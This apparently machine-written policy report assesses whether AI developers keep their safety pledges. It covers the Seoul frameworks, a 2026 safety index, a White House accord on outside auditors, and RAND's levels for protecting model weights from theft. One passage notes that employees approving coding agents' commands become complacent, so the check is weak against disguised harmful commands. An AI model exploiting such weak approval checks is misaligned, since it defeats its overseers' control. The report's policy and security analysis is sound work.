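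Companies published accounts of their own progress, but the researchers did not always accept them. Salesforce took credit for a bug bounty without saying that it covered the company's AI systems. Meta counted its public documents about its models as information sharing, which the researchers treated as a separate promise. They praised Anthropic for a web page that matched each of its commitments to the actions it had taken, but did not treat the page as proof that Anthropic had kept those commitments.

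The third test is the hardest to apply to security, because publishing full details could help attackers. A company could instead let an auditor or a government inspect its defences and publish only the conclusion. The public would have to trust the inspector, but that is better than relying on the company's word alone.

### The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework

The sixteen companies that signed in Seoul in May 2024 included xAI, the French company Mistral and the Chinese company Zhipu, none of which had signed the White House pledges. All sixteen promised the British and South Korean governments that they would publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

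Each framework had to set thresholds beyond which the risk would be intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them. If a company could not do so, it committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all", according to the copy of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents. Companies could withhold details that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the public benefit, but they were still supposed to share more with trusted bodies, such as their home governments.

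The Seoul pledge passes the first test better than the White House pledges do, at least in part, because anyone can check whether a document exists by a certain date. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* keeps a list of them. In March 2025, a month after the deadline, the sixteen original signatories stood as follows:

- **Published a framework:** Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and OpenAI.
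- **Published a draft:** xAI, which completed its framework in August.
- **Published something narrower:** IBM, which summarised its existing AI governance, and Samsung, which covered AI that runs on its devices.
- **Published no framework:** Inflection, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and Zhipu.

Anthropic and OpenAI had policies before the summit, so the pledge did not produce those. But Meta published its framework in the month it was due, and xAI had published at least a draft by March, which suggests that the deadline made a difference. It had little effect on the companies that missed it. METR listed the same four companies as lacking a framework in December 2025, and by mid-2026 Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had not published one.

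The commitment required more than publishing a document. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group that campaigns on AI safety, graded the sixteen companies nine days after the deadline. It judged that ten had not publicly fulfilled every part of the commitment, including Meta and xAI, which had each published a document. Six companies got an F. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-. The group found that even the better companies had vague risk thresholds.

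According to a later comparison by METR, twelve companies had published policies by December 2025, including two that joined the Seoul pledge after its original signatories. Only nine of the policies set capability thresholds, and only eight included conditions for halting development. Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI, all original signatories, had no conditions for halting development, although three of the four had conditions for halting deployment.

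Anthropic's retreat from its duty to pause, in February 2026, raises the question of whether it broke its Seoul commitments. The Seoul text makes no exception for a company whose rivals are careless. It allows a company's approach to "evolve" if the company publicly explains why, as Anthropic did. But this provision covers how a company meets the commitments, and reading it as permission to drop one is a stretch. The text names no one to settle the matter, so a company and its critics can disagree about whether it kept its pledge.

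At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, several companies agreed to let the UK's AI Safety Institute test models before release. Three of the four main developers had reportedly not given the institute access by April 2024, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit: 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the best-known current scorecard, covers much more than these pledges. It grades nine companies on 37 indicators, which range from tests for dangerous abilities to whistleblower protection and military use of AI. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, published the index in July. The evidence, collected up to 3 June, came mostly from public sources, and five companies also answered a survey.

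Seven outside experts graded the companies. Each expert received the evidence for the subjects they knew, gave every company a grade from A to F on each subject, and chose how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the grades within each of six subjects, then averaged the six results. It did not publish individual reviewers' grades.

| Company | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Score out of 4.3, July 2026 | Safety framework, July 2026 | Answered 2026 survey |
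|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | B- | Yes |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | C | Yes |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | C- | Yes |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | D- | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | D- | No |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | D | No |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | F | No |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 | F | No |

Small changes in the letter grades deserve little weight. OpenAI missed a C+, which starts at 2.3, by 0.02, and xAI missed a D- by 0.05. The gap between the top three companies and the bottom three is far too large to be the result of such narrow misses.

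Of the evidence here, the grades for safety frameworks come closest to a 2026 score for the Seoul promise. The reviewers used criteria from SaferAI, a non-profit that rates such frameworks. The criteria cover how a company identifies, measures and reduces risks, and how it decides who is responsible. Z.ai and Alibaba had published no framework, but each got a D-, largely because of the Chinese rules they work under. Mistral got an F. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally, and the reviewers thought this had undermined safety frameworks in general.

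The reviewers graded against absolute standards, and some set very high ones. One reviewer, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, wanted companies to prove that the yearly risk of losing control of AI was below one in a hundred million (Cumming, 2025, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*). No company is close to proving that. When this panel gives a leading company a C, the grade therefore means that the company falls well short of what these experts think the danger requires, not that it is average for its industry.

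Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) cautions that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Two of the 37 indicators add to this worry. One rewards companies for answering the institute's survey, and the other rewards them for endorsing a call the institute promotes to prohibit superintelligence. Both measure cooperation or agreement with the institute more than safety, but two indicators are too few to explain the large gaps between companies.

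Mistral told Axios that the index penalises developers who publish their models' weights. It argued that its customers can add the safety controls they need and that outsiders can examine the models, whereas other companies decide in private what is safe. This is a fair objection to indicators that assume the developer controls how people use a model, but it doesn't explain why Mistral has no safety framework. Meta wrote one even though it had also published the weights of major models.

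The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, said the survey was already affecting discussions inside companies, and cited the growing number of companies that answer it. He has an obvious interest in saying so. xAI, which had answered before, did not respond this time, and its grade fell.

### Where the scorers agree and differ

The scorers treat secrecy about security differently. Wang and colleagues gave a zero when they found no public evidence. The Future of Life Institute left the protection of model weights out of its index because companies disclose so little about it. METR looked only at what policies contain and found measures to protect weights in eleven of twelve. Nearly every company with a policy promises to protect its weights, but few had shown by the end of 2024 that they did so, and outsiders still can't grade how well the defences work.

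The two assessments also judge companies by different standards. Wang and colleagues asked whether a company had done what it promised, while the institute's reviewers asked whether it was doing enough. If a company weakens its promise, its compliance score can rise while the danger stays the same, but the reviewers can mark it down for weakening the promise. Their method is better at detecting such changes, but it depends more on their opinions, and nobody can check it point by point as they can with the 480 published decisions in the White House study.

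The scorers mostly agree on the ranking. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than Meta both in the White House scores for 2024 and in the 2026 index, and Anthropic also led the Midas Project's grades. But all the scorers rely heavily on what companies choose to publish, and that evidence may be getting worse. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that developers became less transparent about their models in 2025, after improving the year before.

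## The 2026 White House accord and the plans for outside audits

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, also known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, and promised President Trump that they would each bring in an outside auditor or evaluator. An auditor could inspect records that a company keeps private, while outside scorers depend on what companies choose to publish. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is two pages long, including a page of signatures.

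Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI, and Jensen Huang for the chip-maker Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although both had made the 2023 White House commitments. All six companies are American, so the accord does not cover the Chinese developers they compete with.

### What the six companies promised

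The accord has four commitments, which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes at length. Each company is to:

1. Run internal controls that monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats. The controls must also ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
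2. "Empower an internal team" to check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. Partner with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", who assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".
4. Give an independent committee of its board the job of receiving reports from all these people and making sure that the company fixes the problems they find.

Each layer is supposed to catch what the one before it missed, but all four deal with the same controls, which the company designs. If those controls don't cover a danger, the internal team, the auditor and the board committee could all correctly report that the controls work as intended.

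The accord also omits some earlier company promises. None of the four commitments covers protecting model weights from theft, which was part of the 2023 pledges. None sets a level of danger at which a company must stop training or delay a release, as the Seoul commitments did.

The accord is only "morally binding", in Trump's phrase, and carries no penalty, so a company that ignores it risks little more than bad publicity and annoying the president. Annoying him could matter a good deal to a company that wants government contracts, but only while he cares about the accord.

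Duball reports that Trump defended self-policing by saying that AI models are complex and hard for outsiders to get into. Trump also said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would catch people who misused them. The first argument is hard to reconcile with an accord that calls for outside assessors. The second is more convincing for crimes whose harm the authorities can undo than for the theft of a model.

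The people involved also disagreed about how much the accord had settled. Amodei and Zuckerberg each called it a start. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as a success in itself and said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The accord's text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations. Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks.

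### The December deadlines

The accord originally had no dates. On 3 December the companies met the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, and agreed to a timetable, which the White House published. The table is based on Stan's (2026) summary in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| What each company is to do | By when |
|---|---|
| Set up a team of its own to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
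| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce a plan, with dates, for its technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Convene independent directors to check that it is keeping to the accord (an aim only) | 31 January 2027 |

The last item is weaker than the others. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House statement, which says the companies "will aim" to have the committee meet by that date. A company whose committee meets in March would therefore not have broken a promise.

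The timetable also has no deadline for finishing an audit. A company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract. The minimum standards are not due until a month later, so the auditor may at first have no agreed standards to apply.

In September, the auditor was to assess whether a company's controls worked as intended. The December statement instead refers to an auditor hired "to monitor model safety", which could mean testing the models themselves. These jobs need different skills and access, and a company could choose the easier one.

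Even so, the dates are an improvement on the September text, under which journalists and campaigners could not have accused any company of being late. From January, they can ask each company whether it has hired an auditor, and who it is.

### What the Super Intelligence Force does

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the Force. According to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, the Force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period to work out how the government should handle rapid progress in AI. That period ends in mid-February 2027, about two weeks after the companies’ internal standards are due. If the Force recommends something stricter, the companies may have to revise their new standards.

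At its first official meeting, the Force commissioned a report from the president's council of science advisers. The report covers three subjects: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and technologies with both civilian and military uses; and the control of models and accountability for them.

So far the Force has mainly brought the companies together, asked for advice and agreed dates. Neither the accord nor the December timetable lets it punish a company. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the Force will now communicate with the companies through the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body. The shared channel is convenient for officials but could make it harder to see which company is falling behind.

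AiSeek's *Trump Administration Imposes New AI Safety Rules* (2026) describes a much stronger role for the Force. It says that on 9 October the administration required all AI companies to report security incidents, with the Force in charge. But the article summarizes two other sources and identifies no penalty or enforcement procedure, so it is too weak a basis for treating the Force as a regulator.

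### How the commitments do on the three tests

The accord's commitments do unevenly on the three tests that Wang and colleagues proposed after studying the 2023 pledges.

| Commitment | Precise? | Targeted? | Verifiable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Partly: it lists dangers, but not how much risk is too much | Mostly, but a company can't fully monitor a model once it has published the weights | Rarely, unless a failure harms an outsider who reports it |
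| Internal team | No: "empower" could mean the right to stop a launch or only the right to complain about it | Yes | The team's existence, but not its influence |
| External auditor or evaluator | No: the text does not define who qualifies, what independence means or what the audit must cover | Yes | Only if the company names the auditor and publishes the scope and results |
| Board committee | Mostly: a company either has one or doesn't, though "independent" is undefined | Less so where a founder can replace the directors | The members, if the company names them, but not what they discuss |

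The commitment to a board committee is the most precise of the four, but it has the least firm deadline. The commitment to an external auditor is one of the least precise, but it matters most to the public because the other three leave the checking to the company's own staff and directors.

Some signatories had already done part of what they promised. OpenAI already had a board committee and Anthropic already had a yearly outside check, so the accord may change little for them. It could matter more at xAI, whose 2025 framework included neither. A fair assessment in 2027 would therefore have to consider what each company added after signing, as well as whether it met the deadlines.

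### What an auditor would need

Under the accord, the auditor checks whether a company's controls work as intended, but the company decides what it intends. Accountants, by contrast, check a company's books against accounting rules that the company did not write. A filter designed to stop half of all requests for help with a weapon works as intended if it stops half of them, but a common standard might require it to stop nearly all of them. The minimum standards due in January are internal to each company, so there could be six different ones.

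The auditor also needs access to evidence. Some documents and a few interviews are enough to check a written procedure, but finding out whether a model tries to break into other systems may require training records, incident logs and unreleased versions of the model. Such access helps the auditor reach a sound judgement, but other people have to take much of that judgement on trust if the company keeps the main evidence out of the public version, as Anthropic did with METR's study of automated research.

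It is harder to keep an audit independent when the company chooses and pays the auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a firm that accepts a narrow scope, runs its tests and issues a favourable report. If the same firm helped to design the controls, it is partly assessing its own work. Customers may also take the report as a general endorsement of the system, even if the scope left out major risks. Desai wants auditors to disclose their commercial relationships before they start, use defined criteria, and have someone else review the quality of their work.

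Finally, an auditor needs a duty to report bad news to somebody who can act on it. Desai gives the example of an auditor who finds a serious security flaw in a frontier model, and a developer who then disputes the finding or tries to narrow the audit. Under the accord, the auditor reports to the board committee. The four commitments don't require anyone to tell the government or the public, even if the committee does nothing. One solution would be for the auditor to publish a short conclusion and the scope of the audit, keep the technical details confidential, and tell the government about any severe danger that the company refuses to fix.

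### The auditors' criticism and the case for the accord

Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells the kind of audit she recommends. Her main complaint is that two developers could both fulfil the accord with assessments of very different quality. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), by a second auditor, argues that a credible market would also protect auditors who do the work properly from being undercut by those who don't. Thorough audits cost more and produce more unwelcome findings, so a company free to choose has reason to prefer a superficial one.

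Both critics would benefit from the rules they propose. Requiring accredited auditors would bring work to established firms and might exclude research groups such as METR, which know much more about testing frontier models than a typical auditing firm. Desai partly acknowledges this, writing that technical evaluators understand models and how to attack them, that assurance professionals understand internal controls and evidence, and that neither background qualifies someone to assess everything. A good audit would probably need both kinds of expertise.

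Auditors have started to combine examinations of security controls with technical tests of AI agents. Desai points to a joint service from AICPA, an American accountants' body, and AIUC, which certifies AI agents. The service includes a standard examination of a company's controls and tests its agents every quarter. Regular retesting matters because a company may change its model several times a year, and an audit of the old version provides little evidence about the new one.

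The auditors' financial interest is a reason to be cautious about the remedy they propose, but it doesn't undermine their criticism, because anyone can read the third commitment and see that it doesn't define an auditor or independence.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, is more favourable. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) calls the accord "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but accepts that it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

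A reasonable argument for starting with a loose agreement is that nobody has settled how to audit a frontier model, so a detailed rule written in September could have locked in a poor method. Congress has had this problem already. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said technological change and a lack of consensus had "rendered obsolete" an earlier House report on AI. But that uncertainty doesn't explain why the accord leaves out simpler rules. Even without knowing which tests will work best, the companies could have promised to name their auditors, disclose what they pay them and publish the scope of each audit.

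### The planned industry standards body

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices for AI safety. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have a more ambitious plan for a standards body modelled on a financial regulator.

Such a body could fill the largest gap in the accord by writing one standard for all developers. It could also license auditors or assign them to companies, to keep developers from choosing lenient ones. Developers understand their models well and could update a technical standard faster than a legislature.

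If the developers control the standards body, they could set the standard at a level they already meet. Appointing outside directors and publishing drafts of the standard would make this harder. The body would also need a way to penalize members that fail, such as publishing the failure or suspending the company.

Only three of the six companies that signed the accord in September support the plan, and Meta, xAI and Nvidia would have to join for it to cover all six. The most careless developer has the least reason to accept strict rules. Unless a law or a major customer requires membership, a company could avoid the body's penalties by staying out or leaving.

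### Government testing before release

A government can also test a model itself. In June 2026, President Trump signed an order creating a voluntary 30-day review period before the release of certain frontier models. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can use it to give national security agencies early access to their most cyber-capable models. The government has no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

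The review can still be useful. If a new model is good at finding security flaws, 30 days gives agencies some time to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems before the public can use the model. Officials may also notice a danger that the company missed and persuade it to delay the release. If the company disagrees, though, the review gives them no power to stop the release. The review also comes late, possibly after the company has used the model internally for weeks.

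Outsiders can't easily judge how well the system works because the White House did not plan to publish its August arrangement with developers for reviewing models. They can't compare what a company shares with what it promised to share. They also don't know, for instance, whether testers must receive a version without the usual safeguards, which would better show what a thief could do with the model. The reported delays in giving Britain's institute early access after the Bletchley summit are another reason for caution.

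The testers' independence also matters. The Commerce Department has its own AI safety centre, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

Political pressure could lead officials to play down a danger in a favoured company's model, or to exaggerate one in a model from a company the president dislikes. Anthropic has reason to worry about exaggeration, since Basu describes Amodei as a "bogeyman" for Trump's political movement. Officials have no power to block releases, which limits both the harm a biased review could do to a company and the protection an honest review can give the public.

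## How well model weights are protected against theft

The September accord does not cover the theft of model weights, and companies publish little about how they prevent it. Most of the public evidence therefore comes from security experts, who estimate which attackers a company's defences could stop. They usually use a scale that RAND published in 2024.

### RAND's scale of attackers and defences

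RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and senior staff at frontier developers. It collected 38 ways to steal weights, ranging from purely digital methods to ones that involve a company's buildings, suppliers or employees. Attackers had already used the vast majority of them against real organisations.

The researchers then divided attackers into five classes by their resources and skill. For each class and each method, the experts estimated how feasible a successful attack would be, on a scale from 1 to 5. They usually assumed that the victim was an average technology company with only basic defences. RAND generally assigned a defence to the lowest security level whose corresponding class of attackers scored above 1 for the method that the defence blocks.

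This produced five security levels, one for each class of attacker. Each level includes all the defences of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of defences it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and more experienced hackers who attack at random | Basic encryption, login with more than a password, records of access |
| 2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort or look for easy targets | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
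| 3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Approval by several people, software that makes the weights hard to copy, an insider-threat programme |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | Hardware limits on outbound data, processors that protect the weights while the model runs, a ban on unapproved devices |
| 5 | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, protection equal to that for top-secret information |

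RAND also calls for two independent layers of defence at level 3, four at level 4 and eight at level 5, so that one failure doesn't expose the weights.

The step from level 4 to level 5 is by far the largest. *Security Forecast*, part of AI 2027's set of forecasts about advanced AI, describes a typical level 4 attacker as a team of about 100 people with up to $10 million to spend. A level 5 attacker has about 1,000 people, up to $1 billion and several years. RAND accordingly defines levels 1 to 4 as systems that can "likely" stop the matching attackers, but level 5 only as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to do so.

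These levels are expert judgements, not measurements. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the 38 methods, and RAND combined their answers into a rough centre of opinion instead of calculating an average. The experts largely agreed about levels 1 and 2 but disagreed fundamentally about the higher levels. Some thought level 3 defences would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states.

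The scores also describe a single operation, but a valuable model will attract more than one. If a company's defences stop 90% of attempts and ten groups each try once, independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

### What the main defences do

Much of the protection comes from limiting how many copies of the weights exist and how many people can access them. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of authorised people falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical. Software can ease this conflict by letting researchers run and study a model without letting them copy the weights.

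Under two-person approval, no employee can open or move the weights alone. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on basic security practices recommends it for all tasks critical to security, because it guards against carelessness as well as malice. An outsider who takes over one employee's account also still needs a second person's consent.

Requiring a second person's approval works only if that person reviews the request carefully. Anthropic noticed a related problem with its coding agents, which ask employees to approve certain commands. Nearly all the commands are harmless, so employees have become less careful, and the check appears weak even against simple attempts to disguise a harmful command. A company that asks for dozens of routine approvals a day could weaken its protection of model weights in the same way.

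Encryption makes a stolen file useless to anyone without the key. It protects weights well while they are in storage or moving between machines, but a computer ordinarily has to decrypt them to run the model. Confidential computing closes much of this gap with special processors that shield the weights during use. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that it was the right next step, although in mid-2024 it wasn't ready for everyday operation.

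To reach RAND's level 4, a company has to build its key rules into the equipment at the most critical points, rather than rely on ordinary software and general-purpose hardware. An administrator, or someone who has stolen the administrator's account, can change a software setting but can't easily change what a purpose-built device is physically able to send.

Insider-threat programmes address the risk from people with legitimate access. The company records what employees do with sensitive systems, looks for unusual behaviour, and trains staff to report concerns. RAND's level 4 adds occasional tests of employees' integrity. The same monitoring can also catch an outsider posing as an employee.

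A company can't make up for a gap in one of these areas by spending more on another. Strong encryption of the main copy doesn't protect the weights if there is a less protected copy on another server.

### How a limit on outbound data buys time

Model weights are unusually large for a secret, and defenders can take advantage of this. A model with 2 trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up its weights), stored at one byte each, would take up 2 terabytes.

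A connection of 10 gigabits per second carries 1.25 gigabytes per second, so it can transfer a 2-terabyte file of model weights in 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes. The security team may still be checking whether the first alarm is real when the transfer finishes.

Suppose the company lets no more than 100 gigabytes a day out of the secure network. Stealing the same file would then take 20 days, which gives the security team more time to notice the unauthorized transfer. If the team cuts the connection after five days, the thief has only a quarter of the file.

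The cap slows a theft but does not stop it, so the company still needs people or software that will notice within those 20 days. The cap also covers only the connections it is installed on, so it does not stop someone from carrying a storage device out of the building or stealing a copy kept elsewhere. Smaller models get less protection, since one with 200 billion parameters could be stolen in two days. The company's training methods and the model's design take up far less space than the weights, so a cap hardly protects them. The cap also does not prevent a rival from imitating the model by collecting its answers, because it has to let answers through.

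A low cap on outgoing data is also hard to maintain when a service has to send answers to its users. At roughly six bytes per English word, 100 gigabytes holds about 17 billion words. A service that sends 500 words a day to each of 100 million people needs three times as much a day. The company would have to set separate caps for separate groups of machines, which raises the total that can leave each day. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about this defence. Some called it extremely useful and nearly free of side effects, while others thought it both ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. They may have disagreed because the first group had a research cluster in mind and the second a popular public service.

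### What the companies say about their own protection

Anthropic has published the most detail about its protections. It has applied its ASL-3 security standard since releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. According to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company took steps to implement the standard before any model required it because it expected that future models might.

Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026 lists ten notable controls. They include limits on outbound data, approval by a second employee, physical security keys for logging in, and a rule that only approved programs can run on employees' devices. Privileged users of its cloud systems must log in again every hour, so a thief can't use a stolen session for long. Anthropic claims only that the limits on outbound data make a large theft slower and easier to detect.

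The same report explains whom the standard is not designed to stop:

- state-sponsored programmes that specifically target Anthropic
- about ten non-state groups with the resources or backing of a state
- "sophisticated insiders"

Anthropic's 2026 definition of a "sophisticated insider" is broader than the term suggests. It covers anyone, regardless of skill, who has lasting access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. When the company removed sophisticated insiders from its standard in May 2025, it said that few employees were in a position to steal a model. Under the 2026 definition, however, the employees it excluded are the ones best placed to do so. Two-person approval and monitoring still make theft harder for them, but Anthropic doesn't claim that its defences would stop them.

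Six months later, a security blog's analysis, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), found the same ten controls and the same excluded attackers. Anthropic added that no frontier developer, itself included, could yet withstand sophisticated insiders and the most capable states. It expected protection to become harder because its models run in more and more data centres, some less secure than others, and attackers' abilities are improving faster than defences. Its own progress against misuse also increases the incentive to steal weights, since stricter customer checks and harder-to-imitate models make the same abilities harder to get by other means.

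Anthropic had attached caveats to six of the ten controls but removed them all from the public version, without saying which controls they applied to. In February it had marked a removal at only one control. The company may have found more weaknesses, or it may have become more careful about publishing them. Readers can't tell which, and it is hard to assess a control without knowing its exceptions. In April Anthropic had also acknowledged errors in its security processes during the development of Mythos Preview. It didn't think they posed a significant risk at the time, but said the same rigour would not be enough for more capable models.

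Other companies have said less, which helps explain the low average score for weight security in the study of the 2023 White House pledges. xAI promises to stop motivated attackers without state backing, which is close to RAND's level 3. Google DeepMind has published recommendations for the whole field, but they don't show what security Google has in place. OpenAI describes some controls that belong at level 3 or higher, such as approval by more than one person, but these don't show that it meets that level, because a single gap elsewhere could still let a thief take the weights.

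### What outside experts estimate

The speaker in *Security*, a May 2025 talk published by the AI safety group FAR.AI, estimated that most frontier developers were just finishing level 2 and moving firmly into level 3, and that a few of the most advanced might have started on parts of level 4. The speaker stressed that none of this was public.

The 2026 newsletter article *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts frontier companies at roughly level 3 on RAND's scale and credits Anthropic with some progress towards level 4. For example, Anthropic's rule about approved programs is a level 4 measure. However, Anthropic limits outbound data through the network, while level 4 calls for a limit built into hardware.

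The two estimates are consistent with slow improvement over a year, but both come from informed outsiders who don't describe inspecting the companies' systems. "Roughly level 3" is also generous in one respect, because RAND's level 3 includes protection against disgruntled employees. A company that leaves every insider with access to the weights out of the threats it claims to protect against is not claiming all of level 3, even if it has some defences from level 4.

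Meanwhile, attackers have become more capable. RAND compiled its lists of defences in 2024 and warned that the feasibility of some attacks could change substantially. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that the time between the discovery of a software flaw and a confirmed way to exploit it fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours in 2026. A crime syndicate with a strong AI model may now be capable of attacks that RAND's experts expected only from states. Defences that met level 3 in 2024 might therefore no longer stop level 3 attackers. Defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws first, so the net effect is uncertain, but a company can't assume that it will stay at its level if it doesn't improve its defences.

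Real thefts would be the best test of these estimates, but the public knows of very few. RAND found one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly (a Meta language model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024). Two leaks are too few to calculate a success rate. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the major state operations they knew of had never become public, so the small number of known thefts is weak evidence that the defences work.

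### Why the top levels take years to reach

Level 5 requires extreme isolation, but a commercial model has to be available online all day to many customers. RAND judged in 2024 that ready-made products and standard industry practice could not defend any internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. It proposed developing special devices that would hold the weights and let only the model's answers out. Building them at the necessary scale would first require research.

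Other parts of level 5 are slow to put in place for ordinary reasons. A company may have to redesign its data centres, and it must either make its own hardware and software or buy from extremely reliable suppliers. It also has to put security ahead of keeping the service running, so if a critical system fails on the isolated network, engineers can't simply plug in a laptop to find the fault.

Anthropic has begun to test how much such restrictions would reduce productivity. In May 2026 it wrote in its Frontier Safety Roadmap that early discussions had left it "skeptical" that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, the period in which it thought powerful AI might arrive. By October it had built prototypes of its main workflows under extreme security and was doing real work in them to measure the loss. It now plans to run some models in isolated environments in the near future.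 The trial did not focus on physical security of the same standard, so it tests only part of what level 5 would involve.

Anthropic's broader deadline is 1 July 2027, by which it aims to complete "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements. In October, it added goals for the physical security of data centres because it is building more of its own. The deadline falls nearly eight months after the company told investors that it had met its automated-research threshold, the point at which it recommends protection even against state-backed teams. In August, it said it could not yet defend against the most capable states.

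*Closing the AI Security Gap* suggests that companies could start sooner by first applying something like level 4 security to the internal models that pose more risk than their best public model. Some of these are more capable than any model available to the public. Others are versions that researchers use for testing, which will answer any request, or versions that staff have deliberately trained to behave badly to study that behaviour. A thief who took one of these versions would not have to remove its safeguards.

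OpenAI's rule for Critical models already covers unreleased ones. But if a company never tests a minor internal version, nobody knows whether it is Critical. The article recommends that each company keep a full inventory of its internal models and screen all of them. Anthropic's February report includes an inventory, though it groups models into broad categories.

Internal models have fewer users than public ones, which should make them easier to isolate. But the most useful internal models are those that engineers connect to the company's code and infrastructure, and cutting these connections would slow their work. Isolation would probably disrupt little work on test versions but much more on the models that matter most.

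### Could companies do it without the state?

RAND concluded that carrying out all of level 5 "will likely require assistance from the national security community". *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) suggests that the private sector may be unable to keep very powerful AI safe and secure.

Intelligence agencies know attack methods that no security firm has published, and they have longer experience than companies of vetting people for secret work. Companies can hire former officials, as RAND implies by calling for staff with intelligence agency experience, but those officials' knowledge goes out of date once they leave government.

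In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study, proposes a national programme covering hardware, software, staff and facilities. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a less centralised effort that is already under way. More than 50 participants, including decision-makers at AI companies, chip suppliers, data centre operators and national security leaders, are working on a technical standard for level 5 and a plan for reaching it.

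The companies, however, have plenty of money. *Closing the AI Security Gap* notes that investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026, and argues that developers should pay for much of the missing research and commit now to whatever improvements are already possible. It still wants the US government to contribute expertise and funding, and it disagrees with those who emphasise the state's role mostly about who should move first.

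State help does not guarantee security either. RAND's examples of severe breaches include several US intelligence agencies, which already had the advantages that state help would give a company. A company might also reasonably hesitate to accept that help, because officials who guard its most valuable asset are well placed to ask for access to it or a say in how the company uses it.

The experts' disagreement about the top of the scale also affects whether companies need government help. Companies can manage alone if level 3 defences really can stop everyone. But if nothing seriously hinders the strongest states, even a national programme would only make theft harder, and it might be safer not to create some models until better protection exists. RAND takes a position between these two. It raised the need for government help at level 5, not at level 3, where a company should already be able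 to stop its own disgruntled employees.

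## Who is allowed to use the strongest models

Someone who wants to misuse a model doesn't need to steal its weights if they can open an account. Any developer that hosts its own models therefore has to decide who may use them and for what.

OpenAI made the best-known early attempt to limit access to a model in 2019 with GPT-2, which could write passages of plausible text. It feared that people would use the model to mass-produce spam and fake news, so in February it published only the smallest version, with about 124 million parameters. It published larger versions in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two graduate students had published their own version of the full model, about six months after OpenAI's first announcement.

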